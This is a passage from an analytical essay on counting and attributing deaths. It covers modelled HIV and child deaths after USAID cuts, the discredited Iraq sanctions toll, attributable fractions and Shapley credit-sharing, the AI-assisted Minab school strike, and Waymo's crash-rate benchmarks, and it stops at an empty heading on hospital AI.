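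HIV is a more direct problem. For the 2016 edition, the GBD's modellers calculated HIV deaths in 47 countries with incomplete registers and substantial HIV epidemics from the number of people infected, the share on treatment, and assumptions about how the disease progresses (*Global, regional, and national under-5 mortality, adult mortality, age-specific mortality*). Suppose a million people in the imaginary country have HIV, and the modellers assume that 8% of untreated and 1% of treated patients die each year.

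| People on treatment | Modelled deaths, treated | Modelled deaths, untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 4,000 | 48,000 | 52,000 |
| 700,000 | 7,000 | 24,000 | 31,000 |

If a donor pays for the extra 300,000 patients, modelled deaths fall by 40% without anyone having recorded a death. A regression of modelled HIV deaths on aid would then find that aid prevents HIV deaths, even if half the pills had sat in a warehouse. Cavalcanti and colleagues' largest effect, a 65% reduction, was for HIV. Their negative control, deaths from road crashes and falls, could not have revealed the problem, because estimates of those deaths don't use the number of people on HIV drugs.

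The HIV result may still be true. The assumed death rates come from studies that followed real patients, and those studies are good evidence that the drugs work. But the regression adds little to that evidence. Its uncertainty intervals are probably too narrow, because the GBD smooths its estimates across years and neighbouring countries, and smoothed data vary less than real deaths.

### AIDS deaths in 2025

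The clearest figures for 2025 so far are for AIDS deaths, and they are very different from the forecasts. *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026), by UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV, puts deaths at 570,000, the lowest number in more than 30 years. International funding for HIV fell by 18% that year, but about 32 million people were on treatment, slightly more than the 31.6 million UNAIDS had earlier reported for 2024.

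Total HIV funding fell by only 6%, because poorer countries pay for 59% of their HIV programmes themselves and raised that spending by 4% (Kapila, 2026, *The HIV Deaths Nobody Can Count*). The cuts also fell mostly on services that take years to affect deaths. For example, the US programme cut its spending on prevention by 51%.

The *Lancet* forecast has no separate figure for HIV, but HIV accounted for 28% of the deaths the study credits USAID with preventing. The same share of 1.78 million would be about 490,000 extra AIDS deaths in 2025. Subtracting these from the year's total leaves only 80,000 AIDS deaths if the aid had continued, which isn't believable when 9 million people with HIV were not on treatment.

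Some of that mismatch arises because the scenario assumed that USAID's funding would fall by 83%, when it fell by nearly 40%. Adjusting for the smaller cut still leaves about 240,000 extra AIDS deaths. If the cut did cause that many, AIDS deaths would otherwise have dropped to 330,000, from the 630,000 that UNAIDS had reported for 2024. Even if HIV's share of USAID's benefit is now only half its 2001–2021 average, deaths without the cut would have had to fall by more than a quarter in one year. The forecast therefore seems to have been wrong about the size of the cut and also about its effect, at least in the first year.

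In mid-2025, UNAIDS projected four million more deaths by 2029, or 800,000 a year, if all American-supported HIV services collapsed. That collapse did not happen. PEPFAR supported nearly as many patients in 2025 as in 2024, so the projection has not been tested. Kapila cites two other projections that are just as hard to compare with recorded deaths. One is of 74,000 extra deaths in seven African countries by 2030, after a 90-day freeze and then a near-total collapse. The other is of 770,000 to 2.9 million across all low- and middle-income countries.

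The estimate of 570,000 deaths doesn't prove that the cuts did little harm. UNAIDS gives a range of 430,000 to 780,000, although much of that error probably affects every year in the same direction. AIDS deaths had been falling for two decades, so they might have fallen further in 2025 without the cuts. The estimate also comes from the kind of calculation in the table above. *Updates to the Spectrum/AIM model for the UNAIDS 2020 HIV estimates* describes how the model follows infected people as their immune systems weaken and they start treatment or die, at rates taken from surveys and patient studies. The low death figure is therefore mostly derived from the treatment figure, so it isn't independent evidence.

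The treatment figure also has weaknesses. American-funded facilities that had treated almost 442,000 people stopped reporting. If modellers assume that those patients are no longer on treatment, the death rates in the table would add about 31,000 deaths a year to the estimate, whether or not anybody died. If they assume that the patients are still on treatment, they will miss those who did die. Fewer patients also had tests to check that the drugs were working. The Center for Global Development reports that 15.2 million PEPFAR patients had a documented measurement of the virus in their blood in 2025, down from 16.8 million the year before. The number without one rose from 3.8 million to 5.3 million.

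HIV also takes years to kill, so somebody who caught it in 2025 because a prevention programme had closed will probably not die of it until the 2030s, even without treatment. HIV testing fell by 22% in the countries that report to UNAIDS, and the number of people taking preventive drugs fell by 38%, according to Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions*. The charity calls the low estimates "surprising" and suspects that some deaths have gone uncounted. UNAIDS (2026) expects the full effects of the cuts to become evident "over the next few years".

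### Child deaths in 2025

Forecasts of child deaths are easy to mistake for recorded deaths. In December 2025, the Gates Foundation published a projection by IHME that deaths before the age of five would rise by about 200,000, from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, which would be the first increase this century. Newspapers widely reported the rise, but it was a modelled estimate for a year that had not ended.

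The UN's figure for 2023 was 4.8 million, and The Bulwark gives the current toll as 4.9 million a year. The difference does not show an increase, because the UN revises its whole series with each edition. Comparing the UN's 4.8 million with IHME's 4.6 million does not show a trend either, because the gap between the two institutions' estimates is as large as the rise that IHME projected.

The UN's child mortality figures are also partly extrapolated. In a country last surveyed in 2022, the estimate for 2025 mostly continues the earlier trend, so it would look much the same whether the cuts had killed no children or thousands.

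The *Lancet* forecast of 690,000 extra child deaths in 2025 is more than three times IHME's projected rise. The two aren't quite comparable, because IHME compared 2025 with 2024, and child deaths would probably have fallen a little without the cuts. A rise of 690,000 would be about 14% of all child deaths, large enough that good surveys should eventually detect it. Revisions to the estimates could easily hide a rise of 200,000, which is about 4%.

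### Egypt and the early verdicts

Aaron Brown found one country, Egypt, that publishes death counts quickly. He wrote in *Reason* that it recorded 46,365 deaths in May 2025, fewer than in May 2024. He calculates that the *Lancet* model would predict roughly 58,000. He concedes that some USAID money may still have been reaching Egypt, that deaths could rise later, and that a single month doesn't show that the aid did no good.

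A bigger problem with his comparison is that the figure of 58,000 is 25% above the recorded number, while in the *Lancet* model even a fall from the highest funding band to the lowest raises deaths by less than 18%. Egypt was also probably in the lowest band already. It has well over 100 million people, so USAID would have had to spend more than $200 million a year there to move it into a higher band. Most American aid to Egypt is military, and economic aid has recently been closer to $125 million a year. If Egypt was in the lowest band, the model predicts no extra deaths from a cut, so the Egyptian data agree with it, but only because the model assigns no effect to aid on that scale.

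Individual cases, such as the three children whom Daniel and colleagues describe, can't settle the size of the toll either.

Charles Kenny, who helped to make the Center for Global Development's forecasts, calls the early evidence "very patchy". In the Center's *The Washington Post’s Optimistic Read on Aid Cuts Doesn’t Hold Up*, he concludes that forecasts of hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths "most likely haven’t (yet) materialized". Besides the smaller cuts and the replacement funding, he points out that clinics used up their stocks while staff worked unpaid, and that people who lose a service don't usually die at once, though both would only postpone deaths. He thinks vaccination has held up so far, but is much less sure about malaria and humanitarian relief. The Center's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* calls for representative data from humanitarian settings.

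The Economist reached a similar conclusion in July, in an article that Hindustan Times also ran as *How many people are dying as a result of USAID’s demise?* (2026). Its answer was "Fewer than academics imagine, but more than Elon Musk will admit". That seems right for 2025, at least for HIV. For people in famines and wars, the evidence is too thin for even a rough estimate.

### Half a million children in Iraq

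Better data have overturned a famous death toll before. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN imposed sanctions that sharply restricted Iraq's trade, and kept them in place after the 1991 war. Iraq had imported about 70% of its food, and reports of hungry and dying children soon followed. In *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) trace how these reports were later reassessed.

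In 1995, researchers used field staff from Saddam Hussein's government to survey households in Baghdad. They reported that child mortality had risen from 33 to about 245 deaths per thousand births, and estimated that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When interviewers went back in 1996 and 1997 with foreign supervisors, they could not confirm many of the deaths. Some had been miscarriages or stillbirths, but the correction got little attention.

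In 1999, Unicef ran a much larger survey of 24,000 households in the parts of Iraq that the government controlled. The government again supplied the interviewers. According to the results, child mortality nearly doubled from 59 per thousand in 1990 to 116 in 1991, and reached 142 by 1998. Unicef's director said that there would have been 500,000 fewer child deaths from 1991 to 1998 if the progress of the 1980s had continued. An independent panel checked the survey and found no problems. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* recounts a later analysis that put the deaths from the war and sanctions between 380,000 and 480,000 "with 95% certainty".

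The first serious doubts came from a 1997 Iraqi census that became known after the invasion of 2003. A working group for a UN inquiry used it to estimate no more than 68,000 excess child deaths between 1991 and 1996. Defenders of the Unicef survey replied, correctly, that the census was poor. But three new household surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, collected birth histories from about 75,000 households in total. The 2004 survey found so few child deaths that its organisers assumed there was a mistake and sent interviewers back to every household, but the numbers were still low. All three surveys put child mortality in the late 1990s at around 40 per thousand, with only a slight rise in 1991.

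Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted. They don't know whether it did so during the interviews or during data entry, so their case for deliberate fraud is an inference, though a strong one. Women do forget or leave out deaths from long ago, but they would not leave out two-thirds of them in three separate surveys. And in the Kurdish north, where Unicef itself supervised the fieldwork, the 1999 survey found that child mortality had dropped back to 68 per thousand by 1993.

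The UN quietly changed its own estimates in 2009, ten years after the survey. By then, people had used the false numbers both to oppose the invasion and to defend it. In 2010, Tony Blair told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that child mortality had fallen from 130 to 40 per thousand because Saddam had been removed.

The interval of 380,000 to 480,000 measured only sampling error, so it did not account for the falsified data. The reversal does not show that sanctions are harmless, in Iraq or elsewhere. Child mortality in Iraq fell little while it kept falling in neighbouring countries, although this slowdown began in the early 1980s, well before the sanctions. A later comparison across countries, *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality*, finds that sanctions harm health about as much as armed conflict does.

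### Data that could test the aid forecasts

The best evidence for 2025 doesn't exist yet, and the cuts have made some of it harder to collect, though nobody has accused a government of falsifying the year's figures. The Demographic and Health Surveys supply much of what is known about child deaths in poor countries. USAID, their main funder, ended its funding in February 2025, and other donors have since paid for part of the work to continue.

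| Data | When to expect them | What they could test |
|---|---|---|
| UN child mortality estimates for 2025 | early 2027 | very little, where the latest survey predates the cuts |
| UNAIDS estimates for 2026 | July 2027 | whether treatment held up, and its likely effect on deaths |
| New household surveys in poor countries | mostly 2027 to 2029 | child deaths before and after the cuts |
| South African death registers for 2025 | around 2028 | adult deaths where PEPFAR's reported patient numbers fell most |

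These dates follow the usual publication schedules and could slip. The UN has considered closing UNAIDS. Brown expects to wait a couple more years for full data on the poorest countries.

The surveys should be the most useful, as long as researchers look at the countries where funding fell most. Suppose a survey covers 10,000 children from before the cuts, of whom 700 died, and 10,000 from a similar period afterwards. Chance alone could make the two groups differ by about 70 deaths, and by more if the survey samples whole villages. A 4% rise in mortality would add 28 deaths, too few to distinguish from chance. A 14% rise would add 98, which is borderline. But in the *Lancet* model, a country that falls from the highest funding band to the lowest has 47% more deaths among young children. That would add 329 deaths, an increase that any competent survey would detect.

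One or two good surveys in countries that lost nearly all of a large amount of aid could therefore test the model better than any global total. Researchers would also need to know how much money each country actually lost. The *Lancet* forecast sets USAID funding to zero from 2026, but the President's Malaria Initiative received $795 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as before, according to CIDRAP's *‘We are worried’: Malaria mounts a comeback after slashed US funding*. If malaria deaths turn out lower than the forecast, that could be because the money continued, and the model's estimate of what aid achieves could still be right.

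## Dividing deaths among causes that act together

Even if surveys led demographers to agree on exactly how many people would have died without USAID, other funders could still correctly claim to have saved the same lives. If one donor bought a patient's drugs and her government paid the nurse who gave them to her, she might have died if either had not paid.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists usually express a cause's part in a death toll as an *attributable fraction* (AF), the share of deaths that would not have happened if nobody had been exposed:

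AF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of people exposed, and the rate ratio is above 1 because the exposure is harmful. If a quarter of 4,000 people are exposed, and 1% of the unexposed and 3% of the exposed die, there are 30 deaths in each group. Without the exposure there would have been 40 deaths instead of 60, so the AF is a third. The formula gives the same answer: 0.25 × 2 / (1 + 0.25 × 2) = 0.33.

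The formula, which *Attributable Risk to Assess the Health Impact of Air Pollution* traces to a 1953 proposal by Levin, assumes no confounders. The result also depends on how researchers group the exposure. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* cites an example in which the attributable fraction was 25% with two exposure categories and 15% with three.

Suppose 12,000 people with HIV attend a clinic in the imaginary country. A foreign donor pays for their drugs and the government pays the nurses, and neither is any use without the other. With both, 1% of patients die each year, or 120 people. If either is missing, 8% die, or 960. The formula can be applied to something beneficial if we treat going without it as the exposure. If the donor withdrew, everyone would be exposed (p = 1) with an RR of 8, so the AF would be 7/8, and 840 of the 960 deaths would be attributable to the missing drugs.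 The calculation is the same for the nurses. The clinic saves 840 lives a year, and the donor and the government can each correctly claim all of them.

If both withdraw, there are 840 excess deaths, but restoring only the drugs or only the nurses would prevent none of them. The same test therefore gives the opposite result, that neither withdrawal, considered separately, caused any deaths.

Attributable fractions therefore don't have to add up to 100%. For example, Cavalcanti and colleagues associated high USAID funding with a 65% fall in HIV deaths. Their RR of 0.35 means that going without the money has an RR of 1/0.35, or 2.86, and an AF of 65% if everyone goes without. Other contributors could still account for more than the remaining 35%. The researchers acknowledge that other donors or local governments "might have similar—or even greater—impacts".

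The governments of poorer countries, which pay for much of their own HIV care, could claim many of the lives that the study credits to USAID, and so could PEPFAR's other agencies. These claims would overlap even if the regression had separated the funders' effects perfectly, which it probably didn't. Each claim can be a good estimate of how many more people would have died without that funder, but adding the claims together counts many people two or three times. The President's Malaria Initiative avoids dividing the credit by reporting that it and its partners together helped to save 11.7 million lives.

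### Deaths brought forward

Even with a single cause and perfect records, it may be impossible to work out how many individual deaths the cause was responsible for. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed this in the late 1980s. Their argument needs only two groups of four people, alike in every way except the exposure:

| Group | Ages at death |
|---|---|
| Not exposed | 60, 70, 80, 90 |
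| Exposed | 50, 60, 70, 80 |

The exposure may have made all four people die ten years early, in which case it contributed to four deaths. Or it may have killed one person at 50 who would have lived to 90, and had no effect on the other three. The ages at death are the same in both cases. A study of four million people would have the same problem, because nobody can observe when an exposed person would have died without the exposure.

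The usual method compares how many exposed and unexposed people have died by some date. By the age of 75, three exposed people and two unexposed people have died, which makes one excess death. By 95 everybody has died and there are no excess deaths, although the exposure has shortened at least one life and perhaps four. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* distinguishes between the *excess fraction*, the share of cases that would not have happened during the study period without the exposure, and the *etiologic fraction*, which also includes cases that would have happened later in the period without it. Researchers normally estimate the excess fraction. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of an allergen at work that causes some employees to develop asthma earlier than they otherwise would have. It seems right to count them as part of the harm.

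Courts generally count deaths that an exposure only hastened. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, an exposure is a cause in law if the event would otherwise have happened later or not at all, so it is a mistake to read an attributable fraction as the probability that the exposure caused a particular person's death. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking and lung cancer, treats the fraction as a lower bound on that probability. A relative risk above 2 therefore makes it more likely than not that the exposure contributed, if the person is typical of those studied, but a relative risk below 2 doesn't make it unlikely.

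Air-pollution researchers have argued about this for years, because their estimates of "premature deaths" use the same formula. Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017) defended one such estimate in *Response to: Premature deaths attributed to ambient air pollutants*. They wrote that they had never meant the numbers to refer to identifiable people, and that many more people probably share the burden than the numbers imply. They accepted that the formula can overcount or undercount attributable cases, and they preferred to count years of life lost.

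Counting life-years avoids part of the problem. In the table, the exposed group lost 40 years of life in total, whether four people lost ten years each or one person lost forty. Counting life-years also distinguishes a death postponed briefly from one postponed for most of a lifetime, which can change which policy looks better. Suppose one programme postpones 1,000 deaths in nursing homes by two years each, and another saves 100 toddlers from dying of malaria, each of whom lives another sixty years. The nursing-home programme averts ten times as many deaths, but it adds 2,000 years of life, while the malaria programme adds 6,000.

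Adding up the deaths averted each year can also count the same person more than once when treatment is lifelong. If a clinic keeps 1,000 people with HIV alive for twenty years, and 8% of them would have died in any year without drugs, it averts 80 deaths a year. Over twenty years that adds up to 1,600 deaths averted among 1,000 people, even though each yearly figure is a fair estimate of how many would die that year if the drugs stopped. The *Lancet* study's total for USAID covers 21 years, so it may include some people several times.

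### Ways of sharing the credit

All the estimates so far remove one cause and leave the others in place. A government deciding whether to end a programme needs this kind of estimate. If 840 people would die because the donor withdrew, the fact that the nurses were also essential doesn't affect that decision.

It is a poor rule for a joint annual report, in which the funders' claims should add up to the number of people saved. Economists divide the credit in such cases using the *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. They suppose that the contributors arrive one at a time, credit each with whatever changes when it arrives, and average each contributor's credit over every possible order of arrival. At the clinic, if the donor comes first, its drugs achieve nothing until the nurses arrive, so the government gets the credit for all 840 lives. If the government comes first,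 the donor gets all the credit. The average is 420 each.

The rules also differ when one contributor could replace another. Suppose a second donor supplies the same drugs, and either donor's supply would be enough for everyone. The three contributors can now arrive in six possible orders. Each donor completes the treatment in only one of them, when the government arrives first and that donor arrives second. The government completes it in the other four.

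| Who gets credit for the 840 lives | Removing one at a time | Averaging over orders |
|---|---|---|
| One donor: the donor | 840 | 420 |
| One donor: the government | 840 | 420 |
| Two donors: each donor | 0 | 140 |
| Two donors: the government | 840 | 560 |

With two donors, either could withdraw without anyone dying, so removing one at a time credits neither donor with saving any lives. That result would be useful to a donor with a better use for its money, but disastrous if both withdrew because of it in the same year.

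Shapley values always add up to the right total, but each share depends on who counts as a separate contributor. If the health ministry pays the nurses and the energy ministry supplies the clinic's electricity, and both are essential, counting them separately instead of as one government reduces the donor's share from 420 lives to 280, although the donor is doing the same thing as before. The share also doesn't predict what would happen if the donor left, since all 840 people would then die.

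Neither rule depends on who was supposed to do what. If the nurses stop coming because the government has stopped paying them, most people would blame the government, even if the donor could easily have paid them instead. Responsibility by duty depends on laws, contracts and promises. It usually gives no number, but it can settle who is to blame when both the drugs and the nurses disappear, a case in which removing one cause at a time would excuse everybody.

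### The school in Minab

Counting the dead was much easier after the American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, than after the aid cuts. At least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and put the total at no more than 168. That maximum is only 7% above the number identified.

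There is also strong evidence about who fired and what they hit. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible. Officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data that labelled the building as a military target. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but satellite images show a fence between the two by 2016. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that UN-appointed investigators concluded the building was the intended point of impact.

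President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", and the White House rejects the UN report. O'Connor (2026) noted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had still not released its own findings by 26 November.

Most of what is known about AI's part comes from unnamed officials. The military was using the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg. Maven recommended the site for the first day's strikes, and some users had expected it, for unclear reasons, to flag old or contradictory records. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.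 Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Other officials describe a different failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency". In Bloomberg's account, people trusted software to make a check that it did not make. Both could have happened, since the military used several systems, but the missing check gives more reason to blame AI than the ignored warnings, which give hardly any. The officials who spoke to Barnes and colleagues in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed human error.

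Suppose that the outdated record and the ignored warnings were both necessary for the strike. AI's share of the 157 identified deaths then depends on what would have happened without Maven:

| Without Maven, would the military have caught the mistake? | AI's share, removing one cause | AI's share, averaging over orders |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 157 | 52 |
| No | 0 | 0 |

There is evidence for both answers. The building had been in American databases as a military site for years, so officers working by hand might have chosen it too. In 1999, long before Maven, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of outdated maps, killing three people. However, Torpey reports that AI cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that the pace of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left less time for checks. But the administration had demanded an overwhelming first attack, and it might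 have rushed its officers with or without AI. The military had also cut its civilian-protection teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and none of them reviewed the site before the launch.

The comparison also depends on how many targets officers would have struck without Maven. If they had struck the same 1,000, they might have made more mistakes. If they could have prepared only 200, they would have had fewer chances to make a mistake, and the school might not have been on the list. An AI system can reduce mistakes per target and still increase civilian deaths if it leads officers to strike more targets.

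Responsibility by duty is easier to judge here, because it doesn't require guessing how the day would have gone without the software. The UN investigators found that the US had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. Palantir has since added features that check for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. That suggests it could have offered these checks before the war, but whether it had a duty to do so depends on contracts that are not public.

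## Driverless cars and hospital AI

Nobody knows how often officers working without Maven would have chosen the school in Minab. Working out how a human driver would have done in place of a driverless taxi is much easier, because police record crashes on the same streets and governments estimate how far people drive there. The evidence is better still for some hospital tools, because researchers have randomly chosen which wards or patients got them.

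### Crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It did so in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company publishes its mileage, and US regulators publish the crashes it has to report. The basic comparison is:

expected crashes = human crash rate on similar roads × miles driven by Waymo

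The reductions below are the ones that Waymo publishes, and the counts follow from them.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo calculates the human crash rate by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police crash records by the miles people drove, excluding freeways and counting only the counties it serves. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it raises the human injury rate to compensate. It then adjusts the rate to match where its robotaxis drive. Suppose downtown streets have six injury crashes per million miles and suburban streets have two. If people do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8, but a robotaxi that does 80% of its driving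 downtown should be compared with a human rate of 5.2.

Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169. In *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Understanding AI reviewed 78 of the company's more serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The comparison with human drivers ignores fault, which is sensible because a car that brakes unexpectedly could cause crashes without being legally to blame.

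### An outside check on the benchmark

Waymo's own staff developed this method and published it in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). In January 2026, Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" of driverless cars' safety (*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, 2026). *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply in The Argument, accepted that outsiders should do more of the analysis but pointed out that the data were available to anyone.

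In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published an outside analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report any contact, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. So the researchers read descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. Of the 736 that were real crashes on public roads with the computer driving, they judged that only 22% would have been reported.

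Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (RR 0.32, 95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Its rate of crashes with a known injury was 81% lower (RR 0.19, 0.11 to 0.32).

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. The researchers consider their method conservative, in that it probably counts too many robotaxi crashes, because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they judged clearly reportable. But the police were also involved in 16% of those judged not reportable, and there were far more of these. Based on these percentages, the police were involved in about 180 crashes in total, compared with the 159 the researchers counted. If the same ratio applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, using the higher number would raise the RR only to about 0.36.

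The two benchmarks differ much more than the two conclusions do. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including the suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. The claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on this geographic weighting.

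We can test how much this matters by making the comparison deliberately unfavourable to Waymo. Waymo's own count, which includes minor injuries that nobody would report to the police, is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all its cities. This is still 55% below the lower human rate from Teoh and colleagues, which is 1.49 with no allowance for unreported crashes. The years and cities don't match exactly, but it is hard to think of a fair benchmark that would remove the whole difference.

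The 95% reduction in serious injuries is less certain because it is based on three Waymo crashes. Waymo requests the police report only when its first report to regulators included an alleged serious or fatal injury, and it leaves the case out if the police report hasn't arrived. But the figure for human drivers includes everyone the police recorded as seriously hurt. If five more Waymo crashes counted as serious-injury crashes, the reduction would be 86%.

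Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, raised another problem with Zipper, which is that many of the cars are empty. According to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. This probably explains only a little of the benefit, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and crashes in which airbags went off fell by the same 82%.

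Koopman also wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major software updates, because an old safety record may not describe the new software. He is right that a bad update could make the record worthless immediately, but a company that reset its count every few months would never have enough miles to measure how often rare events happen. One company's record also can't be applied to another's cars, and Tesla and Zoox publish too little mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This method needs no mileage data, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

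### The rule of three

None of these results is about deaths alone. Human drivers in the United States kill so few people per mile that even a very large driverless fleet may go a long time without a fatal crash, so a record without deaths is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

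In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no worse than the American rate, then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in about 16 months.

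Waymo has driven almost exactly that far, but its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes by the time it reached 127 million miles, one a seven-car crash in San Francisco and the other in Tempe, Arizona. Zipper reports that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

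Each death raises the number of miles required. After two deaths the upper limit is 6.3/n instead of 3/n, and after three it is about 7.8/n. If there were only two fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles to June, the upper limit is 2.3 per 100 million miles, and Waymo would need 578 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to bring it down to the human rate of 1.09. Estimating Waymo's rate to within 20% would require nearly a hundred deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

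Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's first 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes and got one fatal crash for every 64 million miles. That is worse than the American average of one death for every 80 million miles, but the two rates are calculated differently. When two human drivers collide and somebody dies, the national rate counts one death against the miles driven by both cars. Raifman's rate counts the whole crash against Waymo's miles alone, although most of Waymo's crashes involve cars it doesn't own.

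A fairer benchmark is the number of *vehicles* in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 in 222 billion miles of human driving on the kinds of street Waymo used, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. But a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and the count of two may omit fatal crashes between September 2025 and June 2026. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

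### From one fleet to a whole country

The Economist wrote in 2025 that robotaxis "are almost certainly saving lives", and others blame deaths on the rules that slow their rollout. If robotaxis reduce fatal crashes about as much as injury crashes, The Economist is right, but the number of lives saved is small. Waymo drives 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year. If average American drivers covered that distance, about 2.6 people would die, so preventing 82% of those deaths would save about two lives a year.

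People get from two lives to national claims of many thousands by multiplying. More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and 82% of 40,000 is 32,800. The table includes some of the assumptions this calculation leaves out. Apart from the 82%, the table's figures are invented.

| Assumption added | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| Robotaxis drive every mile in the country | 32,800 |
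| They drive only 10% of the miles | 3,280 |
| Those miles are on streets with half the average death rate | 1,640 |
| Cheap rides and empty cars add 30% to the miles | 1,532 |
| The drivers they replace were half as dangerous as average | 532 |

Adoption makes the biggest difference, and no safety study can predict it. The type of road makes the next biggest difference. Waymo has mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, so its record is weak evidence about fast rural roads, where a crash is more likely to kill.

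Extra driving matters less here than critics tend to think, because the assumed reduction in crashes per mile is so large. In Zipper's example, cars are 20% safer but lead to 30% more driving, so crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). With 18% as many crashes per mile, as in Waymo's published rates, cars could drive about five and a half times as far before total crashes rose. Waymo understates this when it writes that driving would have to increase by over 80% to cancel the benefit.

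The last row is the hardest to fill in. Robotaxis compete first with taxis and Uber, whose drivers may be safer than average, and some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. A robotaxi might also replace a drunk driver, in which case the benefit is larger than average. In July 2026 Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* reported that New York's for-hire vehicles were 14 times safer than the city's average driver and had fewer deadly or serious crashes per mile than Waymo. Within three weeks the researchers retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* (Nessen, 2026). There is still no reliable answer to whether robotaxis are safer than the city's for-hire vehicles.

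### Hospital AI and deaths

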